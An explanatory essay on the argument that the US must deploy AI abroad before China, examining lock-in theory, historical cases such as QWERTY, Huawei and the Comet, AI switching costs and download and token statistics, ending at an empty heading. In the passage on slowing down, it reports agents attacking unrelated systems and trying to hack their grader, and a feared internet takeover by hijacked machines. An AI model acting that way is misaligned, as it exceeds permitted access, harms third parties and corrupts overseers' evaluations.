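# Deploying AI first or slowing down, and how speed of adoption affects which values spread

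## What is the argument for deploying AI first?

Since about 2023, American politicians, officials and technology executives have argued that the United States must get its artificial intelligence into use around the world before China does. They argue that whoever supplies the world's AI earns the revenue and gains some power over the customers. They also expect an AI system built in a country with free speech to spread different values and habits from one built under the Chinese Communist Party, and they want American systems to be adopted first. Supporters use the argument against proposals to slow AI down or to make companies test it before release, so much of AI safety policy depends on whether the argument is right.

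Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025 that the outcome of the AI race would depend on whose technology the rest of the world adopted most broadly (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Transcript*). About 4% of people live in the United States and 18% in China, which leaves 78% elsewhere. Smith expected network effects (a product growing more useful as more people use it) to shape that market. He said the lesson from 5G mobile networks and Huawei, a Chinese company that makes equipment for them, is that "whoever gets there first will be difficult to supplant".

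Smith (2025), in *Winning the AI Race*, the written testimony for the same hearing, predicted that the "fastest first mover" would probably win the contest for influence abroad, and that a country which standardised on China's AI platform would probably go on relying on it. Economists call this lock-in: an early choice of technology persists because leaving it costs too much, even if a better one exists. (By Smith's own account, Huawei had outsold Western suppliers who started earlier.)

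Smith may well be right about lock-in, but Microsoft would have wanted the caps on AI chip exports lifted either way. The company was spending more than $80 billion that fiscal year on AI infrastructure and building in more than forty countries. Smith used the testimony to ask for an end to the caps, which limited shipments to places such as India, Poland and the United Arab Emirates. A Reuters report in The Standard described the American industry as having seized on fear of China to lobby for looser export rules.

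### The five claims

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. Countries keep the first compelling AI that reaches them.
2. AI carries the values of the people who make it.
3. The people and governments who use an AI take on some of those values.
4. One's own values are better than the rival's.
5. Moving fast does not cost more than it gains.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Suppose Kenya's ministries adopt an American model this year. They might switch to a cheaper Chinese one in 2028, in which case the early start gained only two years. They might keep the American model for decades but give it their own instructions and data until little of its makers' outlook is left. The outlook might survive but have no effect on users, who could ignore it the way people read a newspaper they disagree with. Or users might absorb the outlook, but it was not worth spreading.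 Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, suggested that leading American developers already make tools that weaken democracy more than they strengthen it, including tools for microtargeted political manipulation. Even if all of that goes to plan, the rush might produce a system that its developers cannot control.

The argument needs all five claims to hold. Someone who gave each claim an 80% chance, and treated the five as independent, would put the chance of all five at 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 33%. This figure is only an illustration, because the claims can hold to different degrees (lock-in might last two years or thirty) and are not really independent. One link between them is alignment, which means making an AI system reliably act on the aims and values its developers intend. Developers can only put their values into an AI on purpose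 if alignment works. If racing leaves less time for alignment, it increases the risks of moving fast and also makes developers less able to spread their values, which was the reason for moving fast.

A narrower version of the argument relies on fewer assumptions. Someone who wants American AI abroad for the export revenue, or to keep allies from depending on Chinese suppliers, can argue for it without any claim about values. They need to assume only that countries will keep what they adopt and that the drawbacks of haste are small enough to accept. It is easy to move from one version to the other. At Smith's hearing Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, mentioned iPhones and the products of Google and Microsoft and told senators, "That's how we have our influence." Shortly afterwards Senator Brian Schatz described the aim of the race as "so that American values prevail internationally".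 Strong iPhone sales abroad are evidence of the influence Altman described, but not, on their own, evidence that American values are prevailing.

### Two races, and what the world would be adopting

The word "race" covers both a development race to build the most capable AI first and a deployment race to have one's AI adopted most widely, at home and abroad. The most capable models at a given time are called frontier models, so winning the development race means having the best one. In written testimony, Smith said a country "can win a lap but lose the race" and distinguished the "innovation race" from exports and diffusion, which is the spread of a technology through an economy or across countries after its invention.

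Smith's main example was electricity. He argued that the countries that gained most from similarly broad technologies in the past were those that used them most widely, which were not always the ones that invented them. The United States overtook Britain in the 1800s by using electricity and machine tools more widely than any other country. Invention alone did much less. Almost 150 years after Edison lit a bulb in 1878, more than 700 million people still have no electricity at home. Smith concluded that diffusion needs trained workers and sound economics as well as good technology. That seems fair, but it is mostly a point about adoption within a country, and it would hold even if no foreign customers were ever locked in.

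A country can build the best AI model and still lose the race to deploy it. Its model may cost too much, or its government may restrict the chips that run it, while a rival's slightly weaker model is cheap and available now. Lisa Su, the chief executive of the chipmaker AMD, told the senators that countries which find American technology hard to get "will choose what is available". Drexel, a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that Chinese labs were months behind American ones, at a fraction of the cost. He thought the more likely outcome could be a world full of cheap Chinese AI, even with American models slightly ahead. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the research firm Rhodium Group, likewise described China as competing differently, with a focus on deployment.

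It also matters which part of AI a country adopts. The AI stack is the set of layers needed to use AI: chips, data centres and cloud services, models, and applications such as ChatGPT. Customers can combine layers from different countries. A ministry might run a Chinese model on American chips, which would count as American adoption if measured by chips alone. But chips don't transmit political values. The claims about values concern models and applications, so a large American share of the hardware does little to support them.

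The two races can conflict, as in the argument over selling chips to China. According to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, objected that such sales are self-defeating because they help improve Chinese models. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House policy adviser on AI, countered that the sales take revenue from Huawei and so slow its progress. Both claims can be true, in which case the sales would add to the American share of hardware while helping China's model developers.

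Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, can be downloaded, run and modified by anyone. Giving a model away spreads it quickly, and it suits businesses and governments whose data is too sensitive to send to an outside supplier. But the maker gives up most control over what happens next, including whether somebody retrains the model to express other values. Open release may therefore be a rather unreliable way to spread the maker's values, even if it speeds adoption.

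### From Senate hearings to government policy

People were already making the values version of this argument in 2023. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. She calls one recurring theme AI nationalism, the belief that American companies promote the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons said that China was insisting its AI reinforce the core values of the Communist Party, and wondered how to promote AI that strengthens open markets, open societies and democracy. Leach, a critic of the industry, thinks this kind of talk shuts out criticism. The witnesses came overwhelmingly from technology companies, which lends her reading some support but has no bearing on whether Coons was right about China.

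*Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) summarises a Washington Post op-ed from July 2024 in which Altman argued that either the United States and its allies or authoritarian governments would lead global AI. "There is no third option", he wrote. He warned that authoritarian governments in the lead could force companies to share user data and could build new cyberweapons. He called for better security, far more data centres and power plants, a policy on AI exports and foreign investment, and international norms. OpenAI, which Altman runs, stood to gain from this construction, and six months later it announced Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project.

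The dangers Altman listed are mostly things a government might do with power, and they would be worth fearing even if chatbots had no effect on their users' values. The two-way choice is harder to accept, because a country can also have its own model developer, as France does with Mistral, or retrain an open-weight model. Many people outside both countries might prefer that.

Government policy moved the same way in 2025. The Biden administration had relied heavily on controlling exports of advanced chips. The Trump administration dropped Biden's last and broadest set of chip rules and, according to CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, began actively promoting American AI overseas. The introduction to *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on 23 July 2025, describes the United States as being in "a race to achieve global dominance".

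The full text, AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), gave two reasons for exporting American AI. Other countries want AI, and if the United States does not sell them the whole stack, they will buy from its rivals, which the White House called an "unforced error". Exports would also stop those rivals from making American allies dependent on them. Neither reason concerns values, which appear instead in the passage on open-weight models. There, the White House wanted leading American models "founded on American values" because such models could become global standards in parts of business and research. While promoting exports, the plan also called for tighter enforcement of chip controls against adversaries.

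According to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, David Sacks, who was then the czar, told an audience in Pittsburgh that if American companies held, say, 80% of the market in five years, "it means we won", and that if Huawei held 80%, something had gone very wrong. On another occasion, covered by MeriTalk, Sacks applied the 80% to global computing power and added, "We want our technology to become the standard." Krishnan told the Axios conference that "the metric is market share". He suggested measuring it by counting tokens, the fragments of text that models process, though nobody has a good way of counting them for Chinese systems.

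Both men came to government from technology investing, where market share is a natural measure of success, and both stood to benefit politically if the administration's policy looked successful. Fortune (2025) reported that Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, moved to sell its stakes in Meta and xAI when he began advising the White House. Selling those stakes removes the most direct conflict of interest but doesn't change the habit of judging success by market share.

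Sacks continued to make this argument in 2026, using it to oppose regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos in January he expressed worry that 1,200 different state AI laws could mean losing the race. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he drew the same conclusion in July from the success of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. But Axios also found that businesses were growing more interested in open-weight models because of cost and a desire for control. If a newcomer can win customers on those grounds, arriving first is worth less than Smith supposed, which makes Kimi K3 an awkward example for Sacks.

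Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, has perhaps the plainest commercial interest, since Nvidia designs the chips that most of this infrastructure runs on. He told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that the country does best when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology" (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The senators had summoned him to talk about chips smuggled to China. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, opened by saying that the race "is not simply about market share" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Scott complained of reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips in data centres in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. On Sacks's measure of computing power, those chips would count towards an American win.

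### Three ways values might spread

People who agree that America should win often disagree, without noticing, about how winning would spread its values. Drexel sorts their views into three models, which depend on different claims in the list of five.

In the model he calls breakaway dominance, one country gets so far ahead in AI that it gains broad power over the others, and its culture then spreads, as British law and language did after the steam engine. Because values spread through power in this model, it hardly matters whether the software itself carries any values or whether customers stay loyal to it. The model does depend on American values being better, on foreigners absorbing them from a dominant country, and on the benefits of speed outweighing the harms. It also depends on a condition that is not on the list, which is that the lead is large enough and lasts long enough for the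 country to become dominant.

Drexel doubts that such a lead will appear, because Chinese labs are too close and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Writing in June 2026, he gave little weight to the possibility that AI would improve itself faster than people could improve it, because even optimistic researchers were growing sceptical. By September, Amodei (2026) was reporting in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable ones, had started across the industry. Breakaway dominance is still not the most likely outcome, but it is harder to dismiss than it was in June.

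Only Drexel's encoded values model needs all five claims. In this model, makers build their ethics into a technology, deliberately or not, and those ethics spread with it. His main example is the internet, which supports the model only in part. American engineers designed it to be open and to resist central control, but China then built the Great Firewall on top of it, with help from American companies. Drexel concludes that technology "neither establishes nor preserves values passively". If he is right, shipping American products is not enough. Somebody also has to decide what democratic AI should do differently, and he thinks Washington has barely started.

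In the last model, emergent control regimes, rival powers slowly build up treaties and inspection bodies to govern a dangerous technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nuclear weapons. This model depends on American values being better ones to write into the shared rules, and on very little else from the list. The rules would bind countries even if they changed AI supplier every month. Drexel thinks wide adoption helps in negotiations, but the advantage goes to whoever drafts workable rules first, rather than whoever deploys AI first. Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953 helped lead to the International Atomic Energy Agency and was also a publicity victory. Drexel concedes that such agreements are hard to plan and always fall short of their supporters' hopes.

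### The case for slowing down

Amodei accepts most of the argument for deploying first but rejects the part about speed. His company, Anthropic, wrote in a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028 that democracies must lead in both AI development and deployment. Yet in September 2026 Amodei called for pacing, which means slowing the growth of AI capability, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. He cited recursive self-improvement and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that was no better aligned could take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers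 much about the danger, but he called current ones an "almost endless gold mine of insight". He argued that an extra year or two of study before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He wanted AI companies to take in outside evaluators and coordinate with one another. He also did not want China to gain from the delay, and according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he supported limits on chip sales and measures against the theft and copying of American models. If Amodei is right about the danger, a country that is first to build AI but cannot control it would not spread its own values or anyone else's.

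Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed the call, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. President Trump answered "Whoever wins AI, wins" and called the companies' fears a hoax. Huang has dismissed the risks as overblown. Sacks, who had left his White House post by then, suspected an established company of wanting rules that would hold back newer rivals, and said that fear of product-liability claims lay behind the talk of altruism. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so its motives deserve the same scrutiny as Microsoft's or Nvidia's. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Amodei acknowledges the American lead limits how far democracies can slow down. The time available for safety work therefore depends on how many months ahead the United States is, and on whether China's developers keep closing the gap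 while American ones hold back.

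## Do countries keep the technology that reaches them first?

Smith's forecast that the fastest first mover would win abroad draws on economic theory from the 1980s. In older textbook models, a chance early lead fades because a product that sells unusually well becomes more expensive to supply, and some buyers switch to the alternative. W. Brian Arthur, then an economist at Stanford, studied technologies that become more useful as more people adopt them. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) showed that early chance events can permanently settle a market for such technologies, and that the winner need not be the better one. Silicon Valley had embraced the theory by the 1990s, according to the Santa Fe Institute's *W. Brian Arthur*, which quotes Eric Schmidt, then at Sun Microsystems: "We launched Java based on Arthur's ideas."

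### How a small lead becomes permanent

In Arthur's model, two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, and each picks a technology and keeps it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people buy it, either because its makers learn from experience or because users benefit from having the same thing as other people.

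Suppose the buyers who prefer A value it at 10 and B at 8, the others value them the opposite way round, and each earlier buyer of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. At first everyone follows their own taste. Now suppose that by luck A has reached 50 buyers and B only 25. A newcomer who prefers B gets 8 + 5 = 13 from A and 10 + 2.5 = 12.5 from B, and so buys A. In general such a buyer chooses A when

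8 + 0.1 × (buyers of A) > 10 + 0.1 × (buyers of B),

which means when A leads by more than 20 buyers. From then on everyone chooses A and the lead only grows. The 20 is the strength of the private preference (2) divided by the benefit from each earlier buyer (0.1). If each earlier buyer adds only 0.01, A needs a lead of 200.

Until one side gets that far ahead, each buyer moves the lead up or down by one, like a running count of heads minus tails. Such a count takes about N² tosses on average to get N away from zero, so a market that locks in at a lead of 20 will do so after about 400 buyers. If the benefit were ten times weaker, the required lead would be 200, and lock-in would take about 40,000 buyers.

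The same arithmetic shows how much moving first helps. If A signs up ten customers before B arrives, and a lead of 20 settles the market, A's chance of taking the whole market rises from 50% to about 75%. If settling the market takes a lead of 200, A's chance rises only to about 52%. Smith's argument therefore requires both an early start and users who gain a lot from other people using the same AI.

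*On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), an earlier version, spelled out the assumptions. Buyers don't look ahead when they choose, and they never switch. Nobody owns either technology, so nobody can cut its price to win customers. Arthur also found that the two technologies can share the market if the benefit from extra users eventually levels off.

The assumption about ownership drew the sharpest criticism. Puffert's *Path Dependence* describes this criticism using a second example of Arthur's, in which everyone at first values A at 10 and B at 4, but B improves three times as fast with use. After 30 buyers B would be as good as A, and after that better, but nobody wants to be among the first 30. The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis replied that a company that owned B would sell it below cost until it caught up, then raise the price. Governments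 can do this too. Smith told the Senate that China was starting to offer developing countries subsidised access to scarce chips and promising to build data centres for them. If he is right, the United States would have to defend any head start against a rival willing to lose money.

Buyers who expect a technology to win have a reason to choose it now, even if it is behind. Arthur found that such expectations can make lock-in more likely. They also give every supplier a reason to claim that it is winning.

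### The typewriter keyboard

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. Christopher Sholes arranged the keys of his typewriter partly to stop the type bars from jamming, and Remington took over manufacturing in 1873. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, argued that the layout's later success owed little to merit. At the start of the 1880s the United States had only about 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rivals were bringing out keyboards that David thought more sensible. Then teachers began teaching touch typing on Remington's layout. Offices bought QWERTY machines because trained typists knew the layout, which gave more typists a reason to learn it. By the mid-1890s the industry had settled on QWERTY.

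David gave three reasons for this. Typists' skills had to match the keyboard, the whole system became cheaper to use as it spread, and typists could not easily undo their training. But manufacturers could change a keyboard cheaply, so they adapted their machines to the typists.

David also thought that the industry had settled on the wrong keyboard. His evidence included US Navy experiments from the 1940s, in which retraining typists on a rival layout patented by August Dvorak paid for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was worse, and the two retold the story in Reason's *Typing Errors* (1996). The Navy had retrained 14 typists on Dvorak's keyboard and given 18 others more practice on QWERTY. The Dvorak group's speed rose by 75% and the QWERTY group's by 28%. But the report compared first and last scores for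 the Dvorak group and averages of four tests for the QWERTY group, which made the QWERTY gain look much smaller. Dvorak was also the Navy's leading expert on such studies, and by one account ran this one. In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days of practice on Dvorak's layout, at four hours a day, to get back to their old QWERTY speed.

Liebowitz and Margolis were right about the Navy study, but that doesn't refute David's account of how QWERTY spread. Puffert, who had been David's research assistant, points out that they never addressed the role of typing teachers. He cites an expert's estimate that QWERTY is about 10% less efficient than the alternatives, but accepts that retraining everyone would cost more than it gained. By contrast, Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, considers the layout an efficient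 answer to the problems of the 1870s.

The argument for deploying AI first depends on early choices lasting, not on QWERTY being a bad keyboard, and everybody in this dispute agrees that QWERTY lasted. But QWERTY also poses a problem for the argument, because its success did not give Remington the market. Competitors adopted the same layout and kept selling typewriters. Something similar has happened with AI models. Many developers, including DeepSeek in China, accept requests in the format that OpenAI introduced, so a programmer can often move an application to another company's model by changing a few lines. OpenAI may therefore have set a lasting standard without securing long-term customers.

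Railways are a better example for Smith. George Stephenson built his early lines to the width of the horse-drawn coal tramways he knew, 4 feet 8½ inches, and more than half of the world's railways still use it. Engineers have usually favoured a wider track, but tracks and trains wear out at different times, and each replacement has to fit what is already there. Spain chose a different width, which somewhat hampers its trade with the rest of Europe, and has kept it because converting would cost an estimated $5 billion. According to Puffert, no significant part of the world has broken free of its early choices of track width.

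### How often pioneers keep their markets

Keyboards and railways became famous partly because they lasted, so they are poor evidence of how often early choices last. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, also looked for pioneers that had failed. Earlier surveys had found that pioneers held a market share of about 30%, but those surveys covered only surviving companies and let them say whether they had been pioneers. In one large database, 52% of businesses said they had been. Golder and Tellis instead used articles and books written as each market was forming. They covered about 500 brands in 50 kinds of product and identified the first seller in 36 of them.

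Of those 36 pioneers, 47% had failed. The average pioneer had 10% of its market, counting failures as zero, and only 11% of pioneers still led. In markets that began after the Second World War, the typical pioneer led for five years. For example, MITS sold the first personal computer in 1975, but IBM, which entered in 1981, led the market when the two researchers were writing.

They also looked at "early leaders", the companies in front when a market first began to grow quickly. These had entered 13 years after the pioneer on average (five years in the post-war markets). Only 8% of them had failed, and 53% still led. These figures suggest that leading during the growth phase matters more than making the first sale. They don't show that a company should wait and come second, because early leaders are by definition followers that had already succeeded, and nobody counted the followers that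 failed.

Most of these products were things like chewing gum and dishwashers, whose buyers gain little from each other, so a defender of the deployment race could reasonably say that AI is different. Video recorders are a closer comparison, because each buyer benefited when others chose the same format. Sony's Betamax reached shops before JVC's VHS, but JVC shared its format with other manufacturers and offered longer tapes, at a time when a Sony cassette could not hold a whole American football game. VHS was already well ahead when video rental took off, so the network effect favoured it over the earlier Betamax. Rental shops stocked more films on VHS, more people bought VHS machines to watch them, and Sony eventually gave up.

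*Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* compared 36 kinds of product and found that pioneers had smaller market shares and failed more often where later entrants could use much better technology. Pioneers also did worse where buyers cared most about quality. AI models improve faster than almost any product in either study, so early customers should be unusually hard to keep.

### The Comet

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner, began carrying passengers for the British airline BOAC in May 1952, more than six years before the first American jet airliner entered service. In January and April 1954, two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 56 people on board, and Britain grounded the fleet. Engineers put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, imitating thousands of flights, until the cabin split. Metal fatigue had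 started cracks at the corners of openings in the skin. De Havilland had tested for fatigue before the aircraft entered service, but its engineers had first put the test section under far more than normal pressure, which strengthened the weak points and hid the problem.

A redesigned Comet crossed the Atlantic with paying passengers in October 1958, about three weeks before Pan Am's first Boeing 707. The 707 carried roughly twice as many people. De Havilland built a little over 110 Comets in total, and Boeing built more than 800 of the 707.

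The accidents delayed de Havilland by four years and gave Boeing and Douglas a public explanation of what had gone wrong to use in their own designs. The accidents probably don't explain the whole result, because the first Comets were small and the American manufacturers might have beaten them with larger aircraft anyway. But few airlines had bought Comets before the crashes, so few had fleets, spare parts and trained crews to give up. A pioneer's advantage is weakest in these early years, when its product is also least proven. A serious accident with an early AI system could send customers to a rival in the same way, if they didn't turn against AI altogether and could tell that the rival's system was safer.

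### Huawei

Smith's own example, Huawei, supports his argument better than the typewriter does. Huawei started later than its Western rivals and, by Smith's account, overtook them partly through Chinese government subsidies. But once installed, its equipment was hard to remove. Early 5G networks ran on top of operators' existing 4G equipment, and radio gear from different suppliers didn't work together easily, so an operator with Huawei's 4G equipment had a strong reason to buy its 5G equipment too.

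Western governments came to see this as a security risk. In July 2020, Britain told its operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, which ministers expected to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. The United States paid its smaller, mostly rural carriers to replace Chinese equipment. The carriers needed nearly $5 billion, but Congress provided only $1.9 billion at first and the rest in December 2024. Germany agreed with its operators in 2024 that they would remove Chinese parts from the core of their 5G networks by the end of 2026 and replace important management software by the end of 2029, but could keep the antennas. In most of Africa, the Gulf and much of Southeast Asia, governments never ordered Huawei out, and it is still a major supplier.

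The European Union at first only advised its member states to restrict risky telecom suppliers. A proposed revision of the Cybersecurity Act would make that advice binding, according to BISI's *EU's Evolving Governance of High-Risk Telecom Technology*. GSMA's *The cost of removing designated third-country vendors from EU telecoms networks* put the cost of removing these suppliers at €30–40 billion. GSMA is the trade body for mobile operators, which would have to pay. The European Commission had estimated €10–13 billion in total, according to TechRadar's *EU's Huawei purge could cost taxpayers a staggering €40 billion*. But ICT Business' *HRV rip out could cost EU up to €40 billion* reported the Commission's estimate as €3.4–4.3 billion a year over five years, or €17–21.5 billion in total.

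Strand Consult, a Danish consultancy critical of Chinese suppliers, objected that operators would replace the equipment gradually during normal upgrades, so the GSMA had counted much spending that would happen anyway. CybersecAsia's *Questions over industry influence surface as EU considers forced removal* (2026) reported similar criticism and noted that several large European carriers had supported the GSMA study. A larger figure, €367.8 billion, appears in The Next Web's *Chinese chamber of commerce puts a $432bn price tag*. It comes from a KPMG study for a Chinese business lobby and covers 18 sectors, from energy to health, so it is little help in estimating the cost for telecoms.

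Beyond the direct cost of replacement, the GSMA's researchers expected prices for mobile network equipment to rise by 24% because fewer suppliers would compete. BEREC (2026), the body of European telecoms regulators, warned that removal could also delay fibre and high-quality 5G.

Even the GSMA's middle estimate of €35 billion is only about €80 for each person in the EU, which a rich group of countries can afford if it is worried enough. But Strand Consult expected the EU to need up to a year and a half to adopt the rules, and operators would then have three years to comply, so the process would end around 2030, a decade after Britain's order. A poorer country with no quarrel with China may never have a good enough reason to start. Huawei's early sales have therefore secured its position for at least ten years in many places, and perhaps much longer in others, so Smith is right that such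 a position is difficult to take away.

### What would tie a country to its AI

Much of AI is easier to replace than Huawei's equipment, which customers installed on masts across a whole country. The table lists the main switching costs, meaning the money, time or data a user loses by changing supplier.

| What ties the customer | What leaving costs | What makes leaving easier |
| --- | --- | --- |
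| Data held by the supplier | Transfer fees, delay, risk of loss | Common file formats; EU law ends cloud switching fees in January 2027 |
| Integrations with other software | Rewriting and retesting | Shared request formats; AI that writes code |
| Staff skills | Retraining | People instruct most models in ordinary language |
| Cloud contracts | Paying for capacity nobody uses | Contracts expire after a few years |
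| Chips and data centres | New hardware and often new software | Chips age quickly, though buildings and power lines last |
| An assistant's memory of its user | Starting again with a system that lacks it | Users can copy out a summary and give it to a rival |

Chips create the strongest ties. Programmers have spent nearly two decades writing software for CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips, and much of that software needs changes to run well on competitors' chips, so a country that has filled its data centres with Nvidia hardware has good reason to buy more.

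The ties are weaker for AI models, partly because their users gain little from one another directly. A telephone is useless if nobody else has one, but a teacher in Nairobi can get a good lesson plan from a model that no one else in Kenya uses. Users do benefit indirectly, because a popular model earns money for improvements and attracts people who write tools for it. But those benefits may level off, and many of the tools work with several models. In terms of Arthur's example, each earlier user seems to add something closer to 0.01 than 0.1.

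Switching models may be much harder for a large institution than for a teacher. Suppose a health ministry spends two years testing a model on local languages, connecting it to patient records and getting doctors to trust it. Switching would mean repeating most of those tests, even if the new model accepted the same requests. AI agents, which act inside other software instead of only answering questions, could make switching harder because they need access to email, payments and files. They could also make it easier by doing the rewriting and testing. It is hard to say which effect will be larger.

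Memory is perhaps the tie between users and an AI assistant that is most likely to grow. After several years, an assistant may have stored detailed information about someone's work, health and family. A user who switched to a competitor could bring the main facts in a written summary, but would probably lose some of what made the old assistant convenient. This affects individuals more than ministries, though a government might hesitate to block an assistant that millions of its citizens depended on.

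### What users do

The best-known evidence on whether people stay with a model comes from OpenRouter, a service that sends customers' requests to many companies' models, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z. In 2025 they studied more than 100 trillion tokens of use. a16z's *The Cinderella Glass Slipper Effect* grouped users by when they first tried a model and found that the earliest groups can stay longer than later ones. The firm's explanation is that some people have a problem no earlier model could solve, and the first model that solves it fits them like Cinderella's slipper, so they stop looking. Later users are more often experimenting, or already have a tool that works, and they move on when something new comes out.

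This supports part of the case for deploying first, since some early users do stay. But they stay because the model was the first to solve their problem, and it may not have been the first to reach their country. Each jump in capability makes new tasks possible, and a different supplier could be the first to handle them. A company could keep its 2025 customers and still fail to win most of the people who start using AI in 2027.

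The data also has limits. a16z has invested in OpenRouter and in many AI start-ups, so it benefits if people believe that a young product can win loyal users early. OpenRouter's customers, many of them software developers, have chosen a service built for switching between models, so they probably switch more readily than a school or a tax office would. That makes it more impressive that some of them stay with one model.

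*The AI Colander*, a July 2026 blog post by the venture investor Tunguz, describes more frequent switching. It reports that start-ups build on whichever model is best one month and send their requests elsewhere the next, and it puts the interval between new chances to bargain at 41 days. At the time, OpenAI's GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 were within a point of each other on a widely used index of capability, and GPT 5.5 cost 28% less to run. The price of a given level of performance was falling about tenfold a year. These figures show why people would want to switch, but not how many do, and start-ups funded by investors have more reason than most to look for low prices.

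### When an early start lasts

A customer has reason to stay when switching would cost more than the customer would gain over the years it expects to benefit. In one invented example, a ministry spends $1 million a year on a model and could get an equally good one for 28% less. If rewriting and testing cost $100,000, the ministry would recover that in a little over four months. In another, a government has spent $500 million on a data centre that costs $50 million a year to run. If it replaced the centre at the same price to cut running costs by 28%, it would need about 36 years to recover the money, and the chips would be obsolete long before then. The gap between the two cases would remain large under quite different assumptions.

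The first claim in the argument for deploying AI first is that countries keep the first compelling AI that reaches them. This is therefore most likely to hold for data centres, chips and long cloud contracts. Even there, the supplier has to avoid an early disaster like the Comet's, and avoid frightening its customers' governments as Huawei did. The claim is less likely to hold for models, but it could if users came to gain much more from sharing a model than they do now, if improvement slowed so that rivals had less to offer, or if institutions built so much around one model that they were unwilling to test another.

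The hardware that is hardest to replace does not carry values, which is a problem for anyone who wants to spread them. To keep American models in use abroad, their makers would have to keep matching competitors on quality and price, or tie the models to something customers cannot easily move, such as a national health records system.

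## Which country's AI is the world adopting, and why?

Whether China or the United States leads in AI adoption depends on the measure. Developers download far more Chinese open-weight models than American ones, and Chinese models handle more of the traffic on OpenRouter. American companies get most chatbot visits, about ten times the revenue of Chinese companies, and most of the money spent on AI chips.

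### Downloads

Most developers who want an open-weight model get it from Hugging Face, an American website. Between January and mid-August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen models were downloaded there about 2.05 billion times, Google's 418 million times and Meta's 227 million times, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). CCPIT is a Chinese trade-promotion body, but the numbers come from Hugging Face. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reported 3 billion Qwen downloads in six months, which seems to be a mistake, since CCPIT describes the 3 billion as a running total across all platforms.

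Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked downloads of about 1,500 of the main open-weight models and found that China's total passed that of the United States in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American ones 723 million. Lambert and Brand cautioned that such totals can mislead because Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files. An automatic software test that fetches the same small model every night adds 30 downloads a month, while a bank that copies a large model once and uses it to serve a million customers adds one. About three-quarters of the downloads were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. When Lambert and Brand compared large models only with others of similar size and age, two American ones, from OpenAI and Nvidia, did exceptionally well.

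Derivatives, which people make by retraining an existing model, are probably better evidence than downloads because they take more work. Qwen had 151,448 derivatives on Hugging Face by the summer of 2026 and Google's models had 82,506, according to Constellation Research. Lambert and Brand found that the Chinese share of new derivatives rose from 10% in November 2023 to 70% in February 2026. So China does lead here, even if raw download counts exaggerate its lead.

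### Tokens

In the week to 22 November 2026, OpenRouter handled 210 trillion tokens, up from about 7 trillion a year earlier. Six of its nine busiest models were Chinese and processed 111 trillion tokens, while the other three were American and processed 19 trillion, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026). Models outside the top nine processed the remaining 80 trillion. The overall gap may be much narrower, because in September the Chinese share across all models was 46.4% and the American share was 35.7%, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Anthropic faturam 10 vezes mais que todas as IAs chinesas* (2026).

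Free models don't explain the Chinese lead on OpenRouter. JDN's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques* dates the lead to 19 March 2026 and calculates that free Chinese models made up only about 10% of the platform's traffic. But OpenRouter handles only a small part of the market. Its figures exclude people who buy directly from a developer, rent a model through a cloud company or use a chatbot on a phone. OpenAI has never ranked first there, probably because most of its customers use OpenAI directly. When OpenRouter was processing about 3 trillion tokens a day, China alone was using 140 trillion, according to SUFE's *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*.

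### Visits to chatbots

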